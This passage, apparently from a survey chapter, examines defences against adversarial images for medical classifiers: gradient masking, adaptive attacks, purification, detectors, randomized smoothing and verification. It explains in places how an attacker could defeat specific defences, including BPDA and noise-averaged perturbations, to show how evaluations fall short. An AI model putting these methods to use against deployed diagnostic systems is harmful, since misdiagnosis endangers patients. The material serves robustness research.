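Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so researchers have looked for other defences. Some redesign the network so that small pixel changes affect it less. Others clean each image before the network classifies it, or try to detect and reject altered images. Published scores for these methods often beat those of adversarial training, but some are high only because the attack used in the test could not find a useful gradient.

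### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it hides them from the attacker but leaves the classifier's errors in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical guarantee, and seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers.

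Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of the problem and a remedy for each:

| Form | Cause | How an attacker recovers a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression | Run the real step forward, but use a simple stand-in for it when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
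| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of repeated computations | Rewrite the image in terms of other variables, so that the gradient bypasses the chain |

Rounding can hide the gradient completely and still give no protection. If software rounds every pixel of an X-ray to one of eight brightness levels before classifying it, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image doesn't change and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

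Now take the linear X-ray classifier from earlier, with 784 pixels and weights of ±0.05, and let the attacker move every pixel by 4/255 in the harmful direction. The eight levels are 1/7 apart. If the brightness values are spread evenly, about 11% of the pixels cross to the next level, and each of those moves by a full 1/7. The average effect on the score is

784 × (7 × 4/255) × 0.05 × 1/7 = 0.615

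This is exactly the effect that the attack had without rounding.

To find the harmful direction, the attacker uses the first remedy in the table, which Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the rounding step, or any other step that returns nearly the same image. The attacker computes g(x) as usual and then takes the classifier's gradient there, as if g did not exist:

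∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each gradient is approximate, so the attack needs more steps. Removing g from the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless against two of the defences.

Under these attacks, the accuracy of five of the seven defences fell to 5% or less, and that of a sixth fell to 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers had added. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

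Masking can also arise by accident, as in the catastrophic overfitting of networks trained with FGSM.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
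- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, an attacker with more information, more freedom or a better method does no better than one with less, probably because the attack is not working properly.

Researchers began to treat the absence of the five signs of gradient obfuscation as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how much to add, shows none of the signs.

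Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.94% without noise in the weights and 60.60% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each attack step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made it less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, noise type and budget that they tested.

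The five signs probably did not reveal this because the noise blurs the gradient without destroying it. Multi-step attacks still beat single-step ones, and a larger budget still helps, but every gradient attack is weaker than it should be.

### What an adaptive attack must include

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to attack the complete defence from end to end, including any cleaning step or detector. Testers should work out why the defence might stop existing attacks and adapt the attack to match. If the defence is random, the attack has to average over the randomness. If it rounds the input, the attack needs a differentiable approximation of the rounding step to compute gradients. If it includes a detector, the attack has to optimise for fooling the detector and the classifier together.

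The attack also has to run long enough. If doubling the number of steps causes more images to be misclassified, the first result overstated the defence's robustness. Attacks that use no gradients and perturbations computed on a similar undefended model serve as cross-checks. Both should succeed less often than the adaptive attack. If either succeeds more often, the defence probably masks its gradients.

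Some papers assume that the attacker does not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this. Carlini and Wagner used the assumption in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak attacker, and they later asked others to stop citing that work to justify the assumption.

Designers may miss weaknesses in their defences even when they test them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had all tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

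That conclusion may be slightly too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and tunes them to the defence. In tests on 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did about as well or better for the rest. A program can therefore do part of the work of designing adaptive attacks, and a defence tested only against AutoAttack may be weaker than it looks.

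Failed attacks cannot prove a defence sound, however many are tried, because one working attack is enough to refute it. A designer's own adaptive test is much weaker evidence than an attack by someone who wants to break the defence, particularly when the designer also chose the settings.

### Robustness from architecture

If some networks are naturally harder to fool, a hospital could gain robustness without adversarial training. In *MedViT*, Nejati Manzari, Ahmadabadi and colleagues (2023) claim natural robustness for a network that combines convolutional blocks, which capture local detail, with transformer blocks, which relate distant parts of an image.

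An optional training step, the Patch Momentum Changer, mixes the internal features of two images. The network standardises the features Z of image A with their own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then rescales them with those of image B:

Z_new = σ_B · (Z_A − μ_A) / σ_A + μ_B

The loss weights A's label by λ and B's by 1 − λ. Nejati Manzari and colleagues intend this to make the network rely more on overall structure than on texture, and to smooth the boundaries between classes. Smoother boundaries would address the sharp loss surface that Ma and colleagues blamed for the fragility of medical classifiers.

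The tests used 224×224-pixel images and ε = 8/255, with FGSM and five steps of PGD at a step size of 4/255. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD. The second column gives the approximate accuracy of always predicting the most common class, calculated from the datasets' class counts.

| Dataset | One fixed answer | ResNet-18 | MedViT-T | MedViT-T with feature mixing |
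|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCTMNIST | 25 | 76.3 / 23.8 / 20.1 | 76.7 / 27.2 / 24.9 | 78.2 / 30.4 / 29.7 |
| TissueMNIST | 32 | 68.1 / 9.6 / 9.0 | 70.3 / 41.9 / 31.7 | 73.4 / 48.0 / 39.2 |
| RetinaMNIST | 44 | 49.3 / 16.7 / 11.7 | 53.4 / 16.8 / 14.5 | 54.5 / 19.7 / 18.0 |
| PathMNIST | 19 | 90.9 / 40.6 / 10.8 | 93.8 / 56.2 / 22.4 | 94.5 / 58.5 / 24.5 |

MedViT does better than ResNet-18 in every comparison, and clean accuracy also rises, which rarely happens with adversarial training. Under PGD, the gain on TissueMNIST is 30 points, but even the best version scores only about 7 points above a classifier that always gives the same answer, and on RetinaMNIST it scores far below such a classifier.

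The ResNet-18 column suggests that the attack was weak. This undefended network kept 20.1% accuracy on OCTMNIST at 8/255, although AutoAttack at half that budget leaves other undefended MedMNIST classifiers near zero. On PathMNIST under AutoAttack at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 0.5% for an undefended 18-layer network, while the ResNet-18 here kept 10.8%. On TissueMNIST, their network fell to 0.0% at only 3/255, while this one kept 9.0% at 8/255. The networks may differ in training and image size, so the comparison does not prove that the attack failed.

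The small difference between FGSM and PGD supports the same conclusion. On OCTMNIST, going from one step to five lowered the best network's accuracy by only 0.7 points. When Rodriguez and colleagues went from one step to twenty on retinal OCT scans, accuracy fell by almost 28 points. MedViT's attack uses a step size of half the perturbation limit, so it can reach the limit in two steps and has only three left to correct its direction.

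Tests of MedViT's components used only FGSM. Replacing its convolutional block with an ordinary ResNet block lowered accuracy on attacked TissueMNIST images from 41.9% to 22.3%, and adding the feature mixing raised it to 48.0%. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone because it was never meant as a strong test. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would show whether MedViT keeps an advantage under stronger attacks or resists only short ones.

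*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* makes a more modest claim for a different design. An ordinary vision transformer records where each patch of the image came from and collects the evidence in a special token. ZACH-ViT does neither and instead averages over all patches, so their order does not affect the output. This could help where the position of a sign of disease matters little to the diagnosis, as in a tissue slide.

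Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared ZACH-ViT with three other networks of under a million weights on seven MedMNIST datasets. They trained each network from random weights on 50 images per class, using five random seeds. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD at a step size of ε/4 and averaged the scores over budgets ε of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

The next table compares ZACH-ViT with ABMIL, a network that weights image regions by their estimated importance. It reports AUC, on a scale of 0 to 1, for BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, for the other datasets.

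| Dataset | ZACH-ViT, clean | ZACH-ViT, PGD | ABMIL, clean | ABMIL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 0.597 | 0.125 | 0.232 | 0.102 |
| PathMNIST | 0.461 | 0.127 | 0.257 | 0.079 |
| BreastMNIST | 0.642 | 0.071 | 0.706 | 0.082 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.813 | 0.231 | 0.804 | 0.309 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.301 | 0.074 | 0.202 | 0.073 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.304 | 0.011 | 0.219 | 0.040 |
| OrganAMNIST | 0.388 | 0.051 | 0.224 | 0.065 |

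ABMIL ranks first on average under PGD and ZACH-ViT second, but all the scores are so low that the ranking means little. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 0.5, and macro-F1 scores of 0.10 on OCTMNIST and 0.11 on DermaMNIST. Under attack, all four networks score below this baseline on these two datasets and on both AUC tasks. ABMIL keeps a larger share of its clean score than ZACH-ViT does, 30% against 18%, partly because its clean score is lower.

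Averaging over budgets also does not show how quickly the networks fail as the budget grows. A network that scores 0.30 at 1/255 and zero at the other three budgets would average 0.075. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero do not claim broad adversarial robustness, and they support ZACH-ViT mainly with its results under ordinary corruptions.

On OCTMNIST, the four networks' macro-F1 scores under this attack range from 0.008 to 0.040, even though they are averaged over budgets as small as 1/255. This is another reason to doubt the 20.1% accuracy of MedViT's undefended ResNet-18 at 8/255, though the measures differ and these small networks were much weaker than the ResNet-18 before the attack.

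The attack failed more obviously in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022). The paper added an attention block, which emphasises selected image regions, to two convolutional networks. On skin images, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 90.5% to 0% at ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255), while the version with attention still did better than guessing.

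On chest X-rays, however, both versions of ResNet-50 were still 80.5% accurate at ε = 0.32. An attacker with that budget can change every pixel by about a third of the brightness range, enough to turn all the mid-tones into one flat grey. Rodriguez and colleagues reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy on chest X-rays to below 1% with a budget of 1/255.

Either PGD could not find the errors, or the networks had stopped using the images. The two versions ended at the same accuracy, as they would if both gave every X-ray the most common label. The other network, InceptionResNetV2, did worse than guessing on the same X-rays above ε = 0.00125 with the attention block, but remained usable up to 0.005 without it. Attention therefore had no consistent benefit in these tests.

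### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning, or purification, is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. It requires no change to the classifier, so a hospital could add it to software it already owns. Many methods add random noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, then remove both.

Wang, Li and Shen (2022), in *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism*, built such a cleaner for skin images. It works as follows:

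1. Make copies of the image at a quarter, half, one and two times its size.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to each copy.
3. Smooth each copy with total variation denoising, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels but also penalises moving far from the noisy image.
4. Average each copy with the copies of the next larger and smaller size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, return all copies to the original size and average them.

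The copies at different sizes are meant to preserve the lesion's texture and outline while the noise disrupts the perturbation. Wang and colleagues tested the cleaner on the eight-class ISIC 2019 collection with a ResNet50 at 224×224 pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DIFGSM is a gradient attack that randomly resizes the image at each step so that its perturbations transfer better to other models.

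| Attack | No cleaning, 2/255 | Cleaning, 2/255 | Cleaning, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 69.1 | 65.7 |
| FGSM | 1.0 | 56.8 | 46.1 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| DIFGSM | 0.04 | 59.7 | 47.8 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 64.3 | 53.6 |

An accuracy of 64.3% under AutoAttack would be remarkable for a lightweight add-on. The best adversarially trained network that Dong and colleagues tested on a three-class skin task kept 34.7%, though at the larger perturbation budget of 8/255.

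Wang and colleagues report no attack computed through both the cleaner and the classifier. They give the attacker full access to the classifier but appear to compute the perturbations on it alone. Such an attacker is unaware of the cleaner, a setup that Carlini and colleagues reject. The results fit this reading, because FGSM, the weakest attack on most networks, damages the cleaned system more than AutoAttack does.

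AutoAttack tunes its perturbation closely to the classifier without the cleaner, so cleaning disrupts it. FGSM's perturbation is cruder, and cleaning weakens it less. DIFGSM, whose perturbation has to work on resized images, also does more damage than PGD after cleaning. An attacker who tuned the perturbation to the cleaner and classifier together would not have this problem.

The cleaner has all three causes of masked gradients: random noise, a denoising routine that may not provide an ordinary gradient, and several repeated stages. An adaptive attacker would run the whole cleaner forward, treat it as absent when computing the gradient, and average over many draws of the noise. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the accuracy of an earlier denoising defence for ImageNet photographs to 0%. The skin cleaner might do better, but only this kind of test could show whether it does.

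The choice of settings also favours the defence. Wang and colleagues searched for the best number of times to repeat the noise and denoising at each attack budget, and used five at 2/255 and three at 6/255. A clinic would have to choose one number without knowing the attacker's budget.

Even if the scores are right, cleaning lowers clean accuracy by 12.9 points at the milder setting. By the break-even formula from the first section, it reduces total errors only if more than 12.9 / (12.9 + 62.3) = 17% of images have been attacked with PGD. At 6/255, the cleaned system scores between 46% and 54% under the attacks in the table. For comparison, a program that labelled every image a mole would score about 51%, because just over half of the collection's images are ordinary moles.

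Cleaning is a more plausible defence against an outsider. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet50 at 6/255 and tested them on MobileNetV2. Cleaning raised MobileNetV2's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.2% to 57.7%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.4% to 60.6%. The share of images that must be attacked for cleaning to break even rises to 36%, because many of the attacks had already failed against the undefended network. An outsider could also put a copy of the published cleaner in front of the substitute model and compute perturbations through both.

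Newer cleaners use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In 2022, Wang and colleagues rejected two cleaners, one of them a diffusion model, because they needed minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, have since trained a diffusion model to clean images in a few steps, and report about 0.2 seconds per image.

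It is less clear whether diffusion cleaners are robust. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that found their gains overestimated, and notes that their randomness may mask gradients. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, vary the noise across the image because adding the same amount to every pixel also damages normal parts of the image and can itself cause wrong predictions. In a skin or retinal image, the details that noise destroys first may be the ones that distinguish two diagnoses.

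Attacks on newer medical systems, which process images and text together, often survive cleaning. *Medusa* (2025) tests four cleaning methods, including a diffusion cleaner, on a system that answers questions by retrieving medical records and images, and finds that they reduce the attack's success only moderately. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports that an attack on medical image-text models stayed effective after Gaussian noise was added. These systems differ from ordinary image classifiers, but the results show that noise does not reliably remove an adversarial perturbation from a medical image.

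### Detecting altered images

A detector flags images that look altered so that a person can check them. It does not change the classifier, so accuracy on clean images need not fall, but every false alarm takes staff time. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 10% of clean images, staff will check about 100 clean images for each attack.

Detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them with adaptive attacks in 2017, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes. Medical Aegis, a detector designed to withstand such attacks, has been tested more rigorously than most medical defences. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) first measured how far an attacker could push the internal signals of a ResNet-50 for retinal photographs. At ε = 4/256, an attack could raise the average signal by 481% near the network's output, but by only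 7% in the first measured layer.

An attacker can therefore disguise the deep signals more easily than the shallow ones. Medical Aegis uses this difference in a two-part defence. The Cushion compresses each image as a JPEG, which leaves less fine detail for an attacker to exploit. The Shield is a set of small networks, one per diagnosis, that check whether signals from several layers look normal for that diagnosis. Yao and colleagues trained the Shield adversarially, on images altered to fool it, with a perturbation budget that grew from 1/256 to 16/256.

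The Shield was tested on retinal photographs and chest X-rays with two classifiers. One adaptive attack imitated the internal signals of a real image, and another pushed those signals toward the normal range for the target diagnosis. Two more used full access to the Shield's weights to target the classifier and the Shield together, with BPDA to get past the JPEG step. All four attacks ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/256, four times the usual budget for MedMNIST.

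The lowest AUC in these adaptive tests was 98.7 out of 100. Without the JPEG step, the Shield scored between 90 and 93 against the attackers who knew its weights. Four older detectors did much worse against the attack that imitates normal signals. One of them, based on the Mahalanobis distance from typical signals, had AUCs between 0.7 and 5.2, so it rated nearly all attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

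Yet an attack designed without regard to the detector was more effective than the adaptive ones. On retinal photographs with the ResNet-50, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation in the l2 norm, lowered the AUC to 92.3. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the Shield overfits to adaptive attacks.

A less favourable explanation is that the adaptive attacks were not as strong as they could have been. The l2 limit is 8/256. If that is an ordinary Euclidean length, no single pixel can change by more than 8/256, so these perturbations also lie within the adaptive attacker's l-infinity budget of 16/256. A fully effective adaptive attack should have found perturbations at least as damaging. By the standards of Carlini and colleagues, failing to do so is a sign that the attack could have been stronger.

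The attack on both the classifier and detector could be strengthened in several obvious ways. It simply adds their losses together, and other weightings might work better. An attacker could also run more steps, restart from more random points, or search without gradients. Medical Aegis may withstand all of these, but the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their own designers.

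Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) make a stronger claim for a more recent detector, but on weaker evidence. Their method, described in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, adds Gaussian noise to a radiology image and measures how far the classifier's output moves. They argue that a little noise hardly affects the output for a genuine image but disrupts a carefully computed perturbation, so the output for an attacked image moves back toward the original diagnosis.

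The detector adds noise to an image eight times, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, and takes the median change. It flags the image if this median exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes on clean images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested it on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs with three pretrained networks. On average, it flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones.

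The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that flips the label. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska excluded failed attacks and images that the classifier had already misclassified before the attack. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable because they change no diagnosis. The larger problem is that the successful attacks stopped as soon as the label flipped.

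An attack that stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary leaves the output p close to 0.5. These classifiers compute p with a sigmoid function, whose slope, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The same small disturbance to the sigmoid's input therefore moves p about 25 times as far for a borderline image as for one classified with 99% confidence. The detector may be recognising borderline images as much as altered ones.

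An attacker can avoid this by continuing the attack after the label flips, until the classifier gives the wrong diagnosis with high confidence. This only requires changing the attack's stopping rule, whether the images are chest X-rays, MRI scans or retinal photographs.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also cite the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of their method. They describe no attempt to make one. Their argument is that a perturbation can hardly survive random noise, but attackers have had a standard way to build such perturbations since before 2018. It is the averaging method that Popovic and colleagues used:

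maximise over δ the average, over random noise η, of L(y, f(x + δ + η)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A perturbation that solves this problem keeps the wrong diagnosis under most draws of the noise, so adding noise is unlikely to change the output back. The attacker could also penalise any difference between the outputs with and without noise, which is what the detector measures. Experiments would be needed to show whether this works at the paper's budgets of up to about 2.6/255. The attack in *When Background Matters* withstood Gaussian noise even though it was not designed against this detector, so the claim of impossibility is hard to accept.

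Adding noise can provide a guarantee if the classifier votes over many noisy copies of the input and the calculation covers every perturbation within the budget, but a threshold on how much the output changes provides none. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* argues that no current defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness. It lists adversarial training among the few defences that have held up under adaptive attack, although it lowers accuracy.

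### What a credible evaluation reports

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their own checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy all of them. A reader can still learn a lot from what a paper leaves out. For a medical classifier, a credible evaluation reports:

- the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, which should include the defence itself;
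- clean accuracy and balanced accuracy with and without the defence, next to the score of a program that always gives the most common answer;
- the result of the same attack on the undefended network, which should fall close to zero at common budgets;
- an attack on the complete defence, with its loss, step size, number of steps and random restarts, and evidence that doubling the steps changes little;
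- accuracy at a series of budgets, up to one large enough to reduce the model to guessing;
- AutoAttack, an attack without gradients and a transfer attack, counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds;
- for a detector, the full trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, including attacks that continue after the label has flipped;
- code and trained weights, so that other people can attack the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did evaluating their security.

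## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, not only those tried in an attack test. Researchers compute certificates either by averaging a classifier's answers over random noise or by calculating the range of scores a network can produce for inputs within the budget. Some medical papers use similar language for methods that offer weaker guarantees.

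### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and records f's answer. It repeats this thousands of times and outputs the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a perturbation can be without changing g's answer.

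Let p be the probability that f answers "melanoma" for a noisy copy of x. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This does the most damage if f answers "melanoma" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else on the other side. A share p of the cloud lies on the melanoma side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the shift, the probability of "melanoma" is still at least

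Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

This exceeds one half, and "melanoma" keeps its majority, as long as the l2 length of δ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f classifies 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies as melanoma. The true p could be slightly below 90%, so the tester uses a lower confidence limit of 89%, at 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23 = 0.31. No perturbation shorter than this can change g's answer, unless the sample was misleading, which is a 0.1% risk. The certificate covers g, not f, and if "melanoma" is the wrong diagnosis, g will give the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius.

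A 4/255 change to every value of a 28×28 colour image has an l2 length of 0.76, so this certificate does not cover it. The table shows the radius for other vote shares at σ = 0.25 and the l-infinity budget each radius covers.

| Lower limit for p | Certified l2 radius | Budget covered, 28×28 colour | Budget covered, 224×224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.7/255 | 0.1/255 |
| 89% | 0.31 | 1.6/255 | 0.2/255 |
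| 99% | 0.58 | 3.1/255 | 0.4/255 |
| 99.93% | 0.80 | 4.2/255 | 0.5/255 |

The last row shows the best possible result with 10,000 copies, which occurs when all of them get the same label. Even then, the guarantee for the larger image covers only half a brightness step per pixel. To cover 4/255 at 224×224, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.9, nearly twice the distance from black to white. A network could reduce this to 0.24 by averaging over blocks of 8×8 pixels, but that would leave a 28×28 image. The makers of MedMNIST warn that shrinking may remove the signs of disease.

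Smoothing is also slow, and it usually requires a network trained on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per image. On CIFAR-10 photographs with σ = 0.5, a smoothed network trained on noisy images classified 63.4% of images correctly, and 41.4% were certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5. A smoothed network trained without noise classified 8.4% correctly. A hospital therefore cannot expect useful certificates from smoothing a diagnostic model it already owns.

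Lin and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs neither noisy training nor repeated passes through the network. They treat the network as linear around the clean image, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and sample from that distribution. They report 85.4% certified accuracy for a network trained without noise. However, the 8.4% came from running the same kind of network on real noisy copies at the same σ, so the approximation seems to be badly wrong there. The radius formula needs a lower bound on the true p, and a confidence interval for samples from an approximation does not provide one.

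### MedRDF's vote

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) describes a voting defence for medical models already in use. The defence makes 10,000 noisy copies of an image, removes some of the noise with a simple filter, and has the existing model classify each copy. It outputs the majority class, or abstains if the two leading classes are too close in votes. The table gives percentage accuracy on DermaMNIST with salt-and-pepper noise, a median filter and a budget of 8/255.

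| Model | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 with MedRDF | 69.0 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 with MedRDF | 68.7 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 69.1 |

With the vote, ResNet-50 is almost 10 percentage points more accurate under seven-step PGD than on clean images, which suggests that the attack did not target the complete defence. Xu and colleagues appear to have computed the perturbations on the underlying model, without the noise, filter and vote.

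The clean scores are also only about 2 points above the 67% accuracy of a classifier that always answers "nevus". One of the rival defences in the paper, a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES, scores between 66.7% and 66.9% on clean images and under every attack, so it probably answers "nevus" for almost every image.

MedRDF's proposition limits the error from randomly sampling noisy copies of the image it receives, but does not guarantee robustness to attack. With α set to 0.001, the vote returns a class other than the true majority class among those copies at most 0.1% of the time. If an attacker has altered the image so that most of its noisy copies are classified as a nevus, the same bound means that MedRDF will return a class other than "nevus" at most 0.1% of the time.

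*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes two procedures, one that predicts a class by voting and one that also computes a certified radius. MedRDF uses only the first. Its Gaussian version could have a certified radius, because the filter and model together count as one classifier f. But if its noise level of 0.1 is a standard deviation, even a unanimous vote would certify an L2 radius of only 0.32, while a change of up to 8/255 per pixel can have an L2 length of 1.52.

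MedRDF also gives doctors a confidence score, the Robust Metric:

RM = K · (n_A − n_B) / n

K is the number of classes, n is the number of copies, and n_A and n_B are the votes for the two leading classes. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors re-examine images with a low score. On a three-class chest X-ray task, ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer or none for 8.6% of unaltered images. A threshold of 1 flagged most of these, but 1.4% of all images were still misclassified and rated robust.

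The score is useful for sorting cases, but it is a vote margin, not a guarantee. An attacker could optimise a perturbation over many random draws of the noise, as in the averaging attacks on other random defences. If the model then classifies 9,500 copies of a melanoma as "nevus" and 300 as "melanoma", the doctor sees the wrong answer with a score of 7 × 0.92 = 6.4 out of a possible 7.

### Verifying a network by calculation

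A verification tool calculates how all perturbations within a budget could affect a network's output, instead of testing a sample of them. With a budget of 4/255, it replaces a pixel value of 0.500 with the range from 0.484 to 0.516, does the same for every other pixel, and works out layer by layer which scores could result. If the true class always has the highest score, the tool has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

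Simple interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds are loose. Suppose two neurons compute the same quantity, which lies between 2 and 3, and the final score is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.5. The score is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, so it gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5 and cannot rule out a negative score.

Better tools keep track of such dependencies. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the set of permitted images as

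x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m

where c is the original image, each vᵢ is one direction of change, and limits on the numbers αᵢ set the budget. A layer that only multiplies and adds transforms this set exactly. The difficulty comes from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If a unit's input could have either sign, an exact tool has to consider both cases. Twenty such units can produce about a million combinations, and forty about a trillion.

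An approximate tool avoids the split by enclosing both cases in one larger set. A proof of robustness remains valid because this set contains every score the network can produce. The set may also contain impossible scores, which can force the tool to return "unknown".

28×28 images suit verification because they require less computation. If each pixel value can change independently, the perturbation has 784 dimensions for a greyscale image of that size and 150,528 for a 224×224 colour image. A convolutional layer of the same design also has 64 times as many units at the larger size, and the verifier might need to split any of them.

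DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, ran two verifiers on small networks for PneumoniaMNIST and DermaMNIST. One network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the other had two convolutional layers. Each of the 16 settings used 20 correctly classified images, for a total of 320 verification problems. The table shows the results.

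| Verifier | Proved robust | Found a counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, which searches through cases | 200 | 49 | 71 |
| α,β-CROWN, which tightens bounds and splits cases | 206 | 111 | 3 |

Marabou and α,β-CROWN never contradicted each other. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 62 of Marabou's 71 unknowns, so an "unknown" is no reason to assume that an image is safe. The paper's text gives slightly different totals across both tools, with 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns.

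On PneumoniaMNIST, the convolutional network had only one counterexample under l-infinity budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, although it had no adversarial training. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that some simple networks are less fragile, but 20 images per setting are too few to confirm it.

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude instead that uniform brightness shifts expose worse failures than l-infinity noise does. The same network had 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts, but those shifts went up to 5/255 and 10/255, while the l-infinity budgets for this network were only 1/255 and 3/255. At equal size, an l-infinity attacker can already apply any uniform shift, so the shift cannot be the harder test. A shift also has only one unknown number, which should make it easy to verify, yet the tools had more trouble with it, perhaps because the encoding let pixels vary independently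 within the larger budget.

For larger networks, the share of images proved robust depends as much on the proof method as on the network. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) includes a convolutional network for handwritten digits that could be robust on at most 84% of images. β-CROWN, a leading method, proved robustness for none of the images, while the new method proved it for 79.5%. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports proofs for 54.5% of images, against an upper limit of 65.0%, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and perturbations of up to 2/255.

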